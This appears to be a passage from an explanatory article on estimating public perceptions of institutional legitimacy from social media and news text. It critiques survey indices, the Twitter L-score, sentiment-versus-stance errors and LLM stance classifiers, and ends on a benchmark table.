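# Inferring whether the public sees its institutions as legitimate from online text

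## What perceived legitimacy is and how it reaches the written record

Perceived legitimacy is the belief among people subject to an authority that it has a right to rule or decide. The authority may be a state, a court, a police force or an election commission. Political scientists usually estimate this belief by surveying a sample of the public. Since about 2010, researchers, governments and firms have also tried to infer it from social media posts and news. They gather texts that mention an institution, label each one as supportive or critical, and use the counts to draw conclusions about a whole population. Early systems relied on word lists. Many newer ones use large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn to read, label and write text by training on very large amounts of it.

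The concept of perceived legitimacy goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Weber, a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it. That faith may come from the order's long history, from a leader who inspires it, or from trust in the legality of the rules. It mattered to Weber because people who think an order is rightful follow it more steadily than people who obey out of habit or self-interest.

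Normative legitimacy, by contrast, is whether an authority in fact has the right to rule, whatever people believe. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, opens by asking both why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. Philosophers answer the second question by testing states against a standard. John Rawls asked whether a state can justify its use of coercion, and Joseph Raz asked whether it really holds the right to rule that it claims. A state could fail either test even though most citizens think it rightful, perhaps because they have heard only its own account of itself, and it could pass even though most of them despise it. Some theorists don't separate belief from justification so sharply. David Beetham objected to Weber that a power relationship is legitimate because "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", which makes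 people's standards relevant as well as their verdict. But surveys and online posts can only provide evidence about people's beliefs.

### Disliking a ruling, accepting the court

Suppose a country's highest court strikes down a rent law. A voter who wanted the law thinks the ruling is wrong. But when an interviewer asks whether the court had the right to decide the case, the same voter says yes, and would object if the government ignored the judgment. The political scientist David Easton introduced terms for this in the 1960s and returned to them in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). The voter has low specific support, meaning approval of current leaders, decisions or results, but high diffuse support, meaning lasting acceptance of an institution even when one dislikes its decisions. Easton counted belief in legitimacy as a form of diffuse support.

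This voter's post that evening will be an angry one about the rent law. People seldom write that a court was entitled to rule against them. A program that scores sentiment (the tone of a text) will classify the post as hostile, and one that scores stance (whether the author is for or against a named target) may well do the same.

People may not separate the two kinds of support as clearly as the court example suggests. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, followed a German panel through 29 waves of interviews between October 2016 and October 2024, using eight indicators that ranged from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. Specific support varied a good deal and diffuse support was steadier, as Easton would have expected, yet the indicators fitted a single underlying dimension. Falls in approval did not systematically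 come before falls in trust, and a change in almost any indicator tended to predict a later change in the others. They also found only weak evidence for Easton's "reservoir of goodwill", the stock of past satisfaction that should protect an institution through a bad year.

This finding comes from one country, Germany, which is a settled democracy. But if approval and acceptance are this closely related, a text-based measure that captures only approval will still correlate with survey measures of legitimacy, and its makers could easily mistake that correlation for proof that it measures legitimacy.

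### What surveys and indices record

Survey researchers mostly ask about confidence. Gallup (2013) asks people whether, in the area where they live, they "have confidence in the local police force, or not". The World Values Survey, an academic project that covers dozens of countries, has a similar question about the police, with four possible answers from "a great deal" to "none at all". Its interviewers have also asked people how much respect there is for individual human rights in the country, and asked them to rate the political system from 1 (bad) to 10 (very good).

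None of these wordings mentions a right to rule. Someone may have no confidence in the police because they arrive late, but still think they have the right to make arrests. Von Haldenwang argued in *Measuring Legitimacy* (2016) that existing measures capture either one specific type of legitimacy, such as that of Western democracies, or general support for a regime, and people can support a regime out of fear, habit or hope of gain. In *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, Gilley (2006) treated a citizen's support as bearing on legitimacy when it reflects a judgment from a public point of view, such as that the regime is good at creating jobs, but not when the citizen's reason is "because I have a job".

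Gilley later built the best-known composite index, which scores 72 states from 0 to 10 on data from around 2000. It covers the state, meaning the lasting structure of rule, but not the government of the day. Following Beetham, Gilley split legitimacy into views of legality, views of justification and acts of consent, and gave justification double weight. *State Legitimacy* (Gilley, 2012) updated the scores for 52 countries. Some of the measures behind the scores had changed by then, judging by the list in *Legitimacy of government and governance* (Arif and Dutta, 2024), although the scores analysed in that paper match the 2006 set.

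| Dimension | Weight | Ingredients in 2006 | Ingredients in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of legality | 25% | Survey answers on respect for human rights, confidence in the police, confidence in the civil service | Survey answers on respect for human rights, confidence in the justice system |
| Views of justification | 50% | Survey answers on the political system, the development of democracy and its working; share of protests that involve violence | Survey answers on confidence in the civil service and on how democratic the country's government is; ratings of repression and political exclusion |
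| Acts of consent | 25% | Turnout in legislative elections; taxes on income, profits, capital gains and property as a share of central revenue | Two figures from the same bodies as in 2006, the election institute IDEA and the International Monetary Fund |

In Gilley's 2006 index, survey-based views of legality and satisfaction with the political system, which cover six of the nine indicators, correlate at 0.72 across countries. Two of the three behavioural indicators are almost unrelated to these survey answers. The share of protests that turn violent correlates at −0.04 with views of legality and −0.03 with satisfaction with the political system, and turnout correlates at 0.08 and −0.01. Gilley did not consider this a fault because he thought the three dimensions jointly define legitimacy, just as income and education jointly define socio-economic status whether or not they rise together.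 Mitchell Seligson and John Booth disagreed and built a rival measure that covers more than the state and uses items that do correlate with behaviour. Their scores for eight Latin American countries correlated at only 0.55 with a replication of Gilley's method. A text measure can therefore agree well with one respectable index of legitimacy and poorly with another.

The weights are also somewhat suspect. Gilley doubled the weight of justification partly on theoretical grounds and partly because this brought the index closer to a World Bank measure of political stability. The index's correlation of 0.64 with stability in Gilley's validity tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence for separating state from government is stronger, because two survey measures of support for the government correlated with the index at 0.43 and 0.51, which leaves most of the variation between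 states unexplained.

In Gilley's 2006 legitimacy index, Denmark scored highest at 7.62 and Russia lowest at 2.27. China ranked thirteenth, well ahead of New Zealand and France. In a version that used only the survey answers, the four highest scores belonged to Egypt, China, Jordan and Tanzania, with Denmark fifth. Egypt scored 8.64 in that version but 5.01 in the full index, which added behavioural data and weights. Gilley warned that fear, repression and poor information may distort the scores of authoritarian states. About a decade after the data were collected, Egyptians brought down President Hosni Mubarak. This does not show that the earlier answers were insincere, since beliefs can change a great deal in ten years, but it is a reason to question surveys as well as text measures rather than treat survey results as the truth.

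The 2012 ingredients pose a different problem, because the repression rating is an outside judgment of how a state behaves and does not measure citizens' beliefs. It comes from the Center for Systemic Peace, a research group, which takes it from a scale that coders fill in by reading US State Department and Amnesty International reports. Iran scored 4.72 in the 2006 set and 2.04 in the 2012 set, and the totals alone cannot show how much of that fall reflects a change in Iranians' beliefs. Users of the index do not always know what it contains. Liu and Lee's *Quantifying Political Legitimacy from Twitter*, which tested a score computed from tweets against the 2012 figures, describes those figures as "computed from UN and WHO data".

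Lamb (2005), in *Measuring Legitimacy*, doubted that any single legitimacy score for "the state" could be taken at face value where a government treats groups differently. Lamb's example was Sudan, whose rulers oppressed the south and west more than the north. In such a country, the national average may not reflect what anyone believes.

### Why researchers turned to text

Despite these faults, the strongest complaint about surveys is that there are too few of them. International surveys began in the 1980s in the rich democracies of Western Europe and North America, and Kwak and Slomczynski's *Measuring Public Opinion Toward Trust in Political Institutions* still describes their coverage of times and places as limited. Statistical pooling helps somewhat. Tai and Solt's *Trust in Civil Servants* (2024) combined 132 surveys into comparable scores for 98 countries between 1986 and 2022, but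 pooling adds no new interviews. Von Haldenwang observed that the shakier a political order's legitimacy appears, the harder it is to test that impression, because countries in upheaval or conflict produce little reliable data and long-lived authoritarian regimes control access to the data that exist.

Online text seems to offer a faster and cheaper alternative to surveys. The fifth wave of the World Values Survey took from 2005 to 2009 to cover 54 countries, while Liu and Lee collected about 300,000 tweets for eight countries in under six weeks. Each new survey means paying for interviews again, whereas a program can label another million posts at little extra cost per post. Survey response rates have also fallen for decades in many rich countries, which makes a good sample more expensive and leaves more doubt about the people who refuse. Some users also want a legitimacy score to use as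 an input to another model. Liu and Lee, whose work began partly at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had in mind a simulation of national conditions that takes such a score as an input but had no good way to generate one.

### From belief to post

Liu and Lee's method explicitly assumes that some fraction of a population will occasionally express an opinion on legitimacy. That is surely true, but it is difficult to establish which fraction does.

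A citizen who accepts or rejects the government's right to rule may say something about it in public or, like most people on most subjects, keep quiet. If she speaks, she may post once or forty times, and a platform or a censor may delete part of what she wrote. The rest counts towards a total only if a researcher's search finds it and a person or a program labels it.

A little arithmetic shows what the steps do together. The number of supportive posts that survive equals the number of accepters, times the share of them who speak, times the posts per speaker, times the share of those posts that escape removal. The same product for rejecters gives the number of critical posts. Dividing one by the other yields an identity, which is an illustration devised for this text and not a published result:

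odds of a supportive post = odds of belief × ratio of speaking rates × ratio of posts per speaker × ratio of survival rates

Each ratio is the accepters' figure divided by the rejecters' figure. "Odds" means the share on one side divided by the share on the other, so 60% against 40% is 1.5. The identity holds if people write what they believe, the search finds both sorts of post equally well, and every label is right. Uneven collection would add one more ratio to the identity, whereas insincerity and wrong labels instead move posts from one side to the other.

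In a hypothetical country of 1,000 people, 600 accept the government and 400 reject it. If 10% of the rejecters post but only 5% of the accepters do, perhaps because contented people have less to say, and all else is equal, with one post each, then 40 posts criticise the government and 30 support it. Accepters are half as likely to post, so the odds of support fall from 1.5 among people to 0.75 among posts, and just 43% of posts are supportive. A researcher who read that figure as public opinion would wrongly report that most people reject the government, even if every post were labelled correctly.

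A country where only 30% accept the government would also produce the same 43% if both sides posted equally often and censors removed three in every seven critical posts. Telling the two countries apart requires outside knowledge of the ratios.

Trends in the supportive share of posts can mislead, as levels can, because events that might change people's beliefs also change who writes. If accepters always speak half as often as rejecters, a fall in acceptance from 60% to 50% lowers the supportive share of posts from 43% to 33%, so the trend is at least in the right direction. But the court's ruling on the rent law gives its opponents a grievance to air and gives everyone else little new reason to write. Suppose acceptance of the court stays at 60% while rejecters become twice as likely to speak. The ratio of accepters' to rejecters' speaking rates then drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the odds that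 a post is supportive drop to 0.375, and the supportive share falls from 43% to 27%, although nobody has changed their mind about the court.

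## Systems built to score legitimacy from text

Liu and Lee, two computer scientists at Pennsylvania State University, published their Twitter score in 2014. To their knowledge, it was the first attempt to compute the political legitimacy of a whole population from social media. *Political Disaffection* (2013) had done something similar, using Italian tweets to track cynicism about politicians and lack of confidence in democratic institutions, and aimed to compare the results with opinion surveys. But disaffection, as political scientists define it, does not include questioning the political order itself, so a disaffected Italian may still think that the state has a right to rule.

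Liu and Lee had no definition of legitimacy that a computer could apply, so they assumed that the concept is related to topics such as justice, human rights, democracy and government. To find the topics, they analyzed articles from political science journals with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One group included "vote", "election" and "party", and they named it "election". Another, with "military", "nuclear" and "threat", became "war". The result is a dictionary of topics, each with a list of keywords. They tried versions with 4, 8, 16 and 20 topics.

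### How the L-score works

The program reduces a tweet to its words and checks which of them appear in each topic's list. Every match adds the keyword's importance, I(w), to that topic's total. Liu and Lee suggest computing it from the word's frequency:

I(w) = freq(w) / √(1 + freq(w)²)

If freq(w) is a plain count, a word that occurs once gets 0.71 and a word that occurs ten times gets 0.995, so in practice most keywords weigh about 1. The program then multiplies each topic's total by a weight for that topic (the weights add up to 1). This gives one number per topic, x₁ to xₖ, and the tweet's score is

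L-score = Δ × √(x₁² + … + xₖ²)

where Δ is the tweet's sentiment, from −1 to 1. The square root is the length of the tweet's vector, which grows with the number of keywords. Sentiment decides whether the tweet counts for or against legitimacy.

For example, an invented tweet might read, "The president stole the election and the senate lets him keep power. Shameful." In this example, there are four equally weighted topics and every keyword has an importance of 1. The election list contains "president", "election" and "senate", the war list contains "power", and the other two lists contain none of the tweet's words. The tweet's vector is then (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), which has a length of 0.79. With a sentiment of −0.8, the L-score is −0.63.

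That seems a fair result for a tweet that plainly denies a president's right to rule. However, the election list also includes "new", "year", "time" and "house", and the war list includes "first", because political scientists use these words too. Another invented tweet, "New year, new house, first time hosting. So happy!", therefore has the vector (1, 0.25, 0, 0), with a length of 1.03. Its sentiment of 0.9 gives it an L-score of 0.93, which raises the country's measured legitimacy by more than the tweet about the stolen election lowers it.

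To score a country from its tweets, Liu and Lee average the L-scores for each day, standardise the daily averages over a time interval, and smooth the series. This could help to spot a week of unusually low scores in one country, but standardising a country's scores against its own record removes the differences in average level needed to compare countries. The country scores in their test appear to be simple averages over the whole period, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 10.

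### Sixteen tries on eight countries

The test used 300,450 English tweets from 28 September to 6 November 2013. Of these, 142,335 came from inside a rectangle around each country (the Geo set), and 158,115 mentioned the country, for example with the hashtag #USA, and could come from anywhere (the Keyword set). Liu and Lee removed very short tweets and location check-ins, but they don't describe any step that would have kept tweets about housewarmings out of the Geo set.

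As a benchmark they took Gilley's 2012 legitimacy scores for Brazil, China, Iran, Japan, Norway, Spain, Turkey and the United States. They also tried two ways of scoring sentiment, one with the full range from −1 to 1 and one with only the two extreme values. Two sets of tweets, two sentiment scales and four dictionaries make 16 versions of the L-score, and each has its own correlation with Gilley's scores:

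| Number of topics | Geo, full sentiment range | Geo, extreme values only | Keyword, full sentiment range | Keyword, extreme values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.45 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.23 | −0.54 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.38 | −0.59 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.31 | −0.63 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Liu and Lee highlight the correlation of 0.80, which has a p-value of 0.017. If tweets and Gilley's scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about once in 58 tests. But Liu and Lee tested 16 versions, and the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, raises it to about 0.27, far above the usual limit of 0.05. The correct figure is probably somewhat lower, because the 16 versions share much of their data and the correction is too strict for overlapping tests. Still, with eight countries, a correlation must reach 0.71 in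 either direction to be significant even without a correction. No other version comes close, and the 16 correlations average 0.08. Even if Liu and Lee had tested only the best version, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 would run from about 0.22 to 0.96, because the sample is only eight countries.

The sentiment scale is a more serious problem. Basing L-scores on the extreme values turns every correlation in the Geo set from positive to negative, and the best result goes from 0.80 to −0.45. A researcher who had tried only the extreme values might have concluded that positive tweets indicate low legitimacy. Liu and Lee remark that these L-scores "show little difference", but that is roughly true only of the Keyword set. If the extreme values record only whether a tweet is positive or negative, the agreement with Gilley must come from how strongly people worded their tweets.

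Liu and Lee also infer from the 0.80 that tweets sent from a country are a better source than tweets about it. When the extreme values are included, tweets sent from the country do worse than tweets about it in all four dictionaries. Liu and Lee acknowledge that the score fits some countries poorly, including Norway, and they ask for tests with more countries, more tweets and other benchmarks. Until someone runs such tests, there is little reason to think the L-score tracks Gilley's index, and even less to think it tracks what citizens believe.

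### A bank on Twitter and in the newspapers

Management researchers usually define organisational legitimacy as the social acceptance of an organisation and its actions. This definition is looser than a belief in a right to rule, so it is easier to count a customer's disappointment as evidence. *Measuring Organizational Legitimacy in Social Media* (Etter, Colleoni and colleagues, 2018) looks for what it calls affect-based responses, which are feelings such as joy or disappointment about something an organisation has done. It treats a publicly expressed feeling as a judgement that adds to the organisation's legitimacy if positive and reduces it if negative. The paper acknowledges that the relationship between affect and legitimacy needs more conceptual work.

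Their case is a large Italian bank, which they call ItalyBank. They collected 36,092 Italian tweets that named the bank between May 2013 and April 2014. Keeping only those with a hashtag and removing those from the bank's own accounts left 14,179 tweets by 5,991 authors. Three people labelled 1,459 tweets as positive, neutral or negative towards the bank, with good agreement, and a program trained on their labels was right about 80% of the time. Because the labels concern the bank and not the general mood of the tweet, they are closer to stance than Liu and Lee's sentiment scores. Only 34% of the tweets expressed any feeling, so the result depends on roughly 4,800 tweets.

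For comparison, Etter and colleagues took every second article about the bank from *Corriere della Sera* and *La Repubblica*, 722 articles in total, and had each coded as endorsing or questioning the bank. They summarised the articles and the tweets with the Janis-Fadner coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1. When every text either endorses or questions the bank, the coefficient is the larger share multiplied by the gap between the two shares, and it is negative if the questioning share is larger. If 80% of articles endorse a bank and 20% question it, the coefficient is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The monthly average for ItalyBank was 0.49 in the newspapers and −0.29 on Twitter. They conclude that citizens judged the bank more negatively than the news media did.

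They may well have, but the two figures can't show it, because the coding rules differ. A newspaper article counted as endorsing the bank unless it contained evidence of a challenge, so a dry report on quarterly results was coded as an endorsement, while a dry tweet about the same results was coded as neutral. This difference can change the sign of the coefficient. If 20 of 100 texts praise the bank, 30 criticise it and 50 simply report facts, the newspaper rule gives 70 endorsing and 30 questioning, for a coefficient of +0.28. The Twitter rule, if neutral texts drop out, gives 20 positive and 30 negative, for a coefficient of −0.12. *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to be careful with the middle category, which is that legitimacy and illegitimacy are not simply two ends of one line, and a lack of approval is not the same as disapproval.

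The paper also describes the trend in two opposite ways. In its results, the Twitter score rises slightly over the year while the rating agency Standard & Poor's lowers the bank from BBB+ to BBB, but in its discussion, citizens' judgements decline and those of the accreditation bodies improve. The bank's score in a yearly reputation survey of 3,000 Italians rose from 56.5 to 57.5 out of 100. Etter and colleagues think this "somehow" confirms the negative mood on Twitter, but a score slightly above the midpoint is weak support for that.

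Many of the angry tweets were about a loss on the purchase of a Ukrainian bank or a plan to move risky assets into a separate "bad bank". Much of the praise was for the bank's support of startups. These are opinions about decisions and results, the corporate equivalent of specific support. The bank had also run its own campaigns on culture and social projects under two of the hashtags, so removing its accounts did not remove its influence on the conversation.

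The method can be defended against part of this criticism. Etter and colleagues hold that public judgements help to construct legitimacy. On that view, tweets are part of what makes up legitimacy, and it matters less whether silent citizens agree with them. *Advancing the Measurement of Organizational Legitimacy, Reputation, and Status* (Haack and Sieweke, 2020) distinguishes first-order judgements, which are people's own, from second-order judgements, which concern what others think. A person who reads a hundred attacks on a bank learns something about what other people think of it, even if the silent majority disagrees. Tweets may therefore be a good guide to what their readers take the general opinion to be. But a researcher who accepts this defence can no longer claim to measure the beliefs of a population, and Etter and colleagues also present their method as direct access to the judgements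 of ordinary citizens.

### What press coverage can stand for

The idea of scoring legitimacy from newspapers long predates Twitter. Deephouse (1996), in *Does Isomorphism Legitimate?*, treated legitimacy as something regulators and the media confer on banks, and found that banks with strategies similar to those of other banks tended to have more legitimacy. The coding rule for ItalyBank's articles comes from this line of work.

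It was not always clear whether the press scores measured legitimacy. Deephouse (2000), in *Media Reputation as a Strategic Resource*, called the overall evaluation of a firm in the media its "media reputation", and found that it improved the performance of commercial banks. Deephouse and Carter (2005) later distinguished legitimacy from reputation. Legitimacy is acceptance that comes from keeping to social norms and expectations, whereas reputation depends on how an organisation compares with others, so a bank could rank below all its local competitors and still be legitimate. But an article that praises a bank's honest dealings could count towards either, and a coder who records only whether coverage is favourable probably could not tell which. Vergne (2011), in *Toward a New Measure of Organizational Legitimacy*, found three families of legitimacy measures in use, based on the codes a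 firm adopts, its links with other organisations and its media coverage, and attributed this variety to the lack of an agreed definition.

Even a perfectly accurate score of press coverage would measure only what journalists and editors published. They choose stories for their news value, follow professional routines and receive press releases from the organisations they write about. Ordinary readers appear mainly in letters to the editor. Coverage can change what readers believe, so it is useful for studying the causes of perceived legitimacy, but it is much less useful for finding out how many people see an institution as legitimate.

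In *The legitimation of international organizations in the media in Eurasian post-socialist countries* (2024), Rybinski and Ring distinguish legitimacy, an audience's belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately, from legitimation, the process that aims to shape such beliefs. They set out to measure legitimation. They search 1,255,294 articles from 20 newspapers and news sites in Russia, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland and Hungary, mostly from 2018 to 2020, for mentions of the United Nations, NATO, the World Health Organization (WHO) and nine other targets.

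The program scores each article by looking up its words in a list of positive and negative words, adding up their values and dividing by the article's length. In one version of the analysis, it then subtracts the outlet's average score, since some papers are more negative than others whatever the topic. A regression relates the score to the article's topic and to the organisations and powerful politicians it mentions.

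Articles about health score about 0.044 lower than articles with no clear topic, and a single mention of the WHO goes with a further drop of about 0.012. Without the correction for topic, much of the negative tone of pandemic coverage would have been attributed to the WHO. The remaining drop still describes the tone of whole articles, so it doesn't show whether the negative words were about the WHO or something else in the same story. A mention of NATO goes with a rise of about 0.005, and most of the other organisations also have small positive values, whereas earlier studies, mostly of established democracies, had found mainly negative coverage.

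These figures describe media coverage rather than public opinion, and Rybinski and Ring mostly avoid confusing the two. They deliberately mixed pro-government and critical outlets, which gives a wider range of published views but doesn't weight them by how many people share them. States also control or monitor the media in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Differences between countries may also reflect what there is to report. Parizek (2023) argues that news in rich and powerful countries is likely to concentrate on the central politics of international organisations, while news in poorer countries concentrates on those organisations' work on the ground. An article about a new UN clinic and an article about a row in the Security Council will probably differ in tone even if readers in both places think equally well of the UN.

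### Reactions and self-presentation

Other researchers have used Twitter to study single organisations and programmes. Mahrenbach and Pfeffer (2023) study India's Aadhaar identity programme in *Measuring political legitimacy with Twitter*. In *The World Health Organization in a Post-COVID-19 Era*, Warin (2022) examines how the pandemic affected the WHO's legitimacy, using a measure that requires reading hardly any text. It is based on an unofficial rule among Twitter users that a tweet was poorly received if it gets far more replies than retweets or likes. Warin collected the WHO's 46,667 tweets from April 2008 to November 2021 and divided the retweets they received by the replies. A high ratio is supposed to mean that the message met little controversy.

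The ratio fell during the pandemic, and Warin concludes that opinion of the WHO was probably still favourable but that people challenged it more. The paper's yearly totals complicate this conclusion. Retweets per reply had already fallen from 29 in 2016 to 17 in 2019, before the pandemic, and then dropped to 6 in 2020 and 4 in 2021. Likes per reply rose from 20 in 2016 to 28 in 2019, then fell to 13 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. So in the years before the pandemic, the WHO appears to have been losing legitimacy if measured by retweets but gaining it if measured by likes. Warin prefers retweets because earlier research suggested that they reflect public reactions better.

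Replies are also a doubtful sign of rejection. Someone who replies to ask the WHO whether a vaccine is safe during pregnancy may be asking because she accepts its authority. Warin adds a sentiment analysis as a check and finds that surges in retweets mostly go with positive language. However, the check seems to use the text of the WHO's own tweets, so it would show that the WHO writes in a positive tone, as press offices usually do.

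Studies of new companies also rely on the organisation's own accounts. *Predicting new venture survival* (2019) uses more than 187,000 tweets from the accounts of 253 new ventures to compute their "online legitimacy", which it describes as a measure of social appreciation. Its machine-learning models distinguished failed ventures from surviving ones in up to 76% of cases. The significance of this accuracy depends on the share of ventures that survived. If 70% did, a program that always predicted survival would be right 70% of the time. Even accurate prediction would not prove that the score measures legitimacy. A company running out of money may tweet less or announce fewer products, and a program could learn to recognise this without any information about what the public thinks.

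Jno-Charles, Singaram and colleagues (2025), in *Determining when a new venture is legitimate*, try to find the moment when a startup becomes legitimate, which fits the everyday sense that at some point people stop asking whether a company is real. They collected 21,687 Twitter and Facebook posts from 105 makers of wearable devices that had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They derived three features of language that should mark legitimation from theory, then used changepoint analysis, a method that finds the date at which a series of measurements shifts. The startups wrote the posts themselves, however, and founders may begin to write like an established firm long before anyone treats them as one, or go on writing like beginners after their customers have accepted them.

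### What the systems called legitimacy and what they measured

| Work | What it called legitimacy | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lee | Acceptance of the authority of a law, government or civil system | Tone of English tweets, weighted by words common in political science |
| Etter and colleagues | Social acceptance of an organisation and its actions | Favourable and unfavourable tweets about a bank, and newspaper articles that did or did not challenge it |
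| Deephouse | Endorsement of banks by regulators and the media | Regulators' and journalists' evaluations |
| Rybinski and Ring | Audiences' belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately | Tone of articles that mention the organisation |
| Warin | The authority to rule, as people see it | Retweets of the WHO's tweets divided by replies |
| *Predicting new venture survival* | Social appreciation | Patterns in ventures' Twitter content that go with survival |
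| Jno-Charles and colleagues | A threshold that a new venture crosses | Shifts in the venture's own language |

None of these systems would reliably detect that the voter who hated the ruling on the rent law still accepted the court's right to make it. If she wrote that the judgment was a disgrace, Liu and Lee's program would count her post against the state's legitimacy, provided that it contained a few of the program's keywords, and the method of Etter and colleagues would count it against the court's. Warin's ratio would fall if she posted her complaint as a reply to the court's own announcement, but it might rise if she retweeted the announcement with the same complaint added. The methods for new ventures would leave her out because they would use only the court's posts.

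Etter and colleagues took their rule for coding newspaper articles from earlier research. It comes closest to measuring legitimacy, because coders look for challenges to an organisation's structure and mission. But they put challenges to its actions and performance in the same category, so an article about one bad investment by a bank gets the same code as one arguing that the bank should not exist.

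## Turning a text into a judgement about legitimacy

To tell those two articles apart, researchers need a more exact question than whether a text is favourable. When they label texts about an authority, they may be asking whether the tone is negative, whether the author opposes the authority, or whether the author denies its right to rule or decide. Only the last question is directly about legitimacy, and answering the other two doesn't settle it. The invented posts below all concern the court that struck down the rent law.

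| Post | Tone | Stance towards the court | The court's right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This court gets everything wrong and I can't stand the chief justice. Still, it was their decision to make." | Negative | Against | Accepts |
| "Nobody elected these judges, so nobody has to obey them." | Fairly neutral | Against | Denies |
| "So happy tonight! Tomorrow we march to shut down that fake court for good." | Positive | Against | Denies |
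| "Disgusted that the minister is ignoring the judgment. The court's word is final." | Negative | For | Accepts |
| "Oh, wonderful. The judges have spoken, so I guess we can all stop voting." | Positive on the surface | Against | Unclear |
| "Two years to hear one rent case. Pathetic." | Negative | Against | No claim |

Five of the six authors are against the court, but only two plainly deny its right to decide. The sarcastic post is hard to interpret because a reader must notice that "wonderful" means the opposite, and then decide whether the joke about voting is a complaint about one ruling or a claim that judges have taken a power that belongs to voters. One post may not contain enough information to tell which.

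### How a program arrives at a label

Programs that use word lists add up or average word scores, as Rybinski and Ring's did for newspaper articles. Some lists also include modifiers. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) gives an example in which "good" scores 0.7 and "very" multiplies the next word's score by 1.15, so "very good" scores 0.805. The result measures tone. It does not depend on whom the author is praising or attacking, and "wonderful" raises the score of the sarcastic post.

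A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model that has learned to predict missing words from their context. Researchers then train it further to reproduce the labels that people have given to a set of texts. Because it takes context into account, it can treat "trust" differently in "I trust this court" and "I'd trust this court to ruin anything". It learns to predict whatever people labelled, so if they labelled tone, it will predict tone, however advanced the model is. Another version receives a text and a statement, such as "The author accepts the court's authority", and estimates whether the text implies the statement.

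To classify a post with a prompted LLM, the researcher writes a prompt that describes the task in ordinary language and includes the post. A script then converts the model's answer into a label. This method requires no training examples, though the prompt can include a few. The researcher can also ask the model to reason before answering, and can easily ask it directly about a right to rule. But each rewording of the prompt creates a slightly different classifier, and getting the same answer on repeated runs doesn't show that the answer is correct.

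### When tone stands in for stance

Bestvater and Monroe (2023), in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, tested what happens when researchers measure tone but draw conclusions about opinion. One of their examples is the Women's March of January 2017, a protest against the incoming Trump administration. Felmlee and colleagues had scored 2.5 million tweets about the march with a word list and taken their mostly positive tone as a sign of broad support. Bestvater and Monroe labelled 20,000 of these tweets by hand, once for tone and once for stance towards the march, and trained a classifier on the stance labels. Support was even higher than the tone suggested. Many supporters wrote angrily about the threats they were marching against, so a negative tweet about the march was more likely to come from a supporter than from an opponent.

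The error was worse in tweets about Brett Kavanaugh, whose nomination to the US Supreme Court in 2018 led to bitter hearings over an allegation of sexual assault. Both sides were angry, and the correlation between tone and stance was only 0.03. Bestvater and Monroe scored their classifiers with F1, which has a maximum of 1. It combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong in a category) with recall (the share of texts in the category that the classifier finds). A classifier trained on tone reached 0.95 for tone but did little better than chance for stance. One of the same kind trained on stance labels reached 0.94 for stance.

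They then examined whether conservative users were more likely to support Kavanaugh. The relationship was strong when they used stance labels but disappeared when they used labels from the best tone classifier. A researcher relying on the tone labels would have concluded that people of all political views disliked him. A study of a court's legitimacy could easily make the same error, because the court's critics and defenders may be equally angry after a controversial ruling.

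LLMs still have this problem if the prompt asks for sentiment when the researcher wants stance. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) asked three models to label the sentiment, emotional tone or stance of 2,390 tweets about politicians. The models mostly treated "sentiment" as emotional tone. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus matched the hand-labelled stances far better when the prompt asked for stance. Burnham estimates that a researcher who asks for sentiment will get the right opinion label at most about two-thirds of the time.

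### How well current models detect stance

Griswold and colleagues compared word lists, fine-tuned classifiers and LLMs on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from around the 2020 US election. Two people scored 626 tweets by ordinary users on a scale from −1 (against the candidate) to 1 (for). GPT-4o's scores, produced without extra training, correlated with theirs at about 0.78. Apart from the older GPT-3.5, the highest correlation from any other method was 0.54, which a fine-tuned sentiment classifier reached on tweets that mentioned only Biden. Tweets that mentioned both candidates were especially hard for word lists, because praise for one candidate is often criticism of the other. On these tweets, the word list VADER had a correlation of −0.10 (indistinguishable from zero) when Biden was the target.

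Training GPT-4o on 200 hand-scored tweets per candidate produced the highest correlations, but they were often within the margin of error of those from a prompt with examples or step-by-step reasoning. The ranking was similar for 20,442 tweets by members of Congress, where Griswold and colleagues used each author's party as a stand-in for stance. GPT-4o reached 0.80 for Biden and 0.89 for Trump, while VADER reached only 0.19 for Biden.

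These correlations show that GPT-4o ranks tweets well, but not that it accurately counts how many are supportive or critical. If a program scored every tweet 0.3 too low, the correlation would be the same, but many mildly supportive tweets would count as critical.

GPT-4o is also an old model. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in September 2026 on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. They also tested Jev, a model built to choose from a fixed set of options, and a small model from 2024 that they fine-tuned for each task. The scores are F1 averages over the labels "favour", "against" and "neutral", as percentages.

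| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 79.9 | 60.9 |

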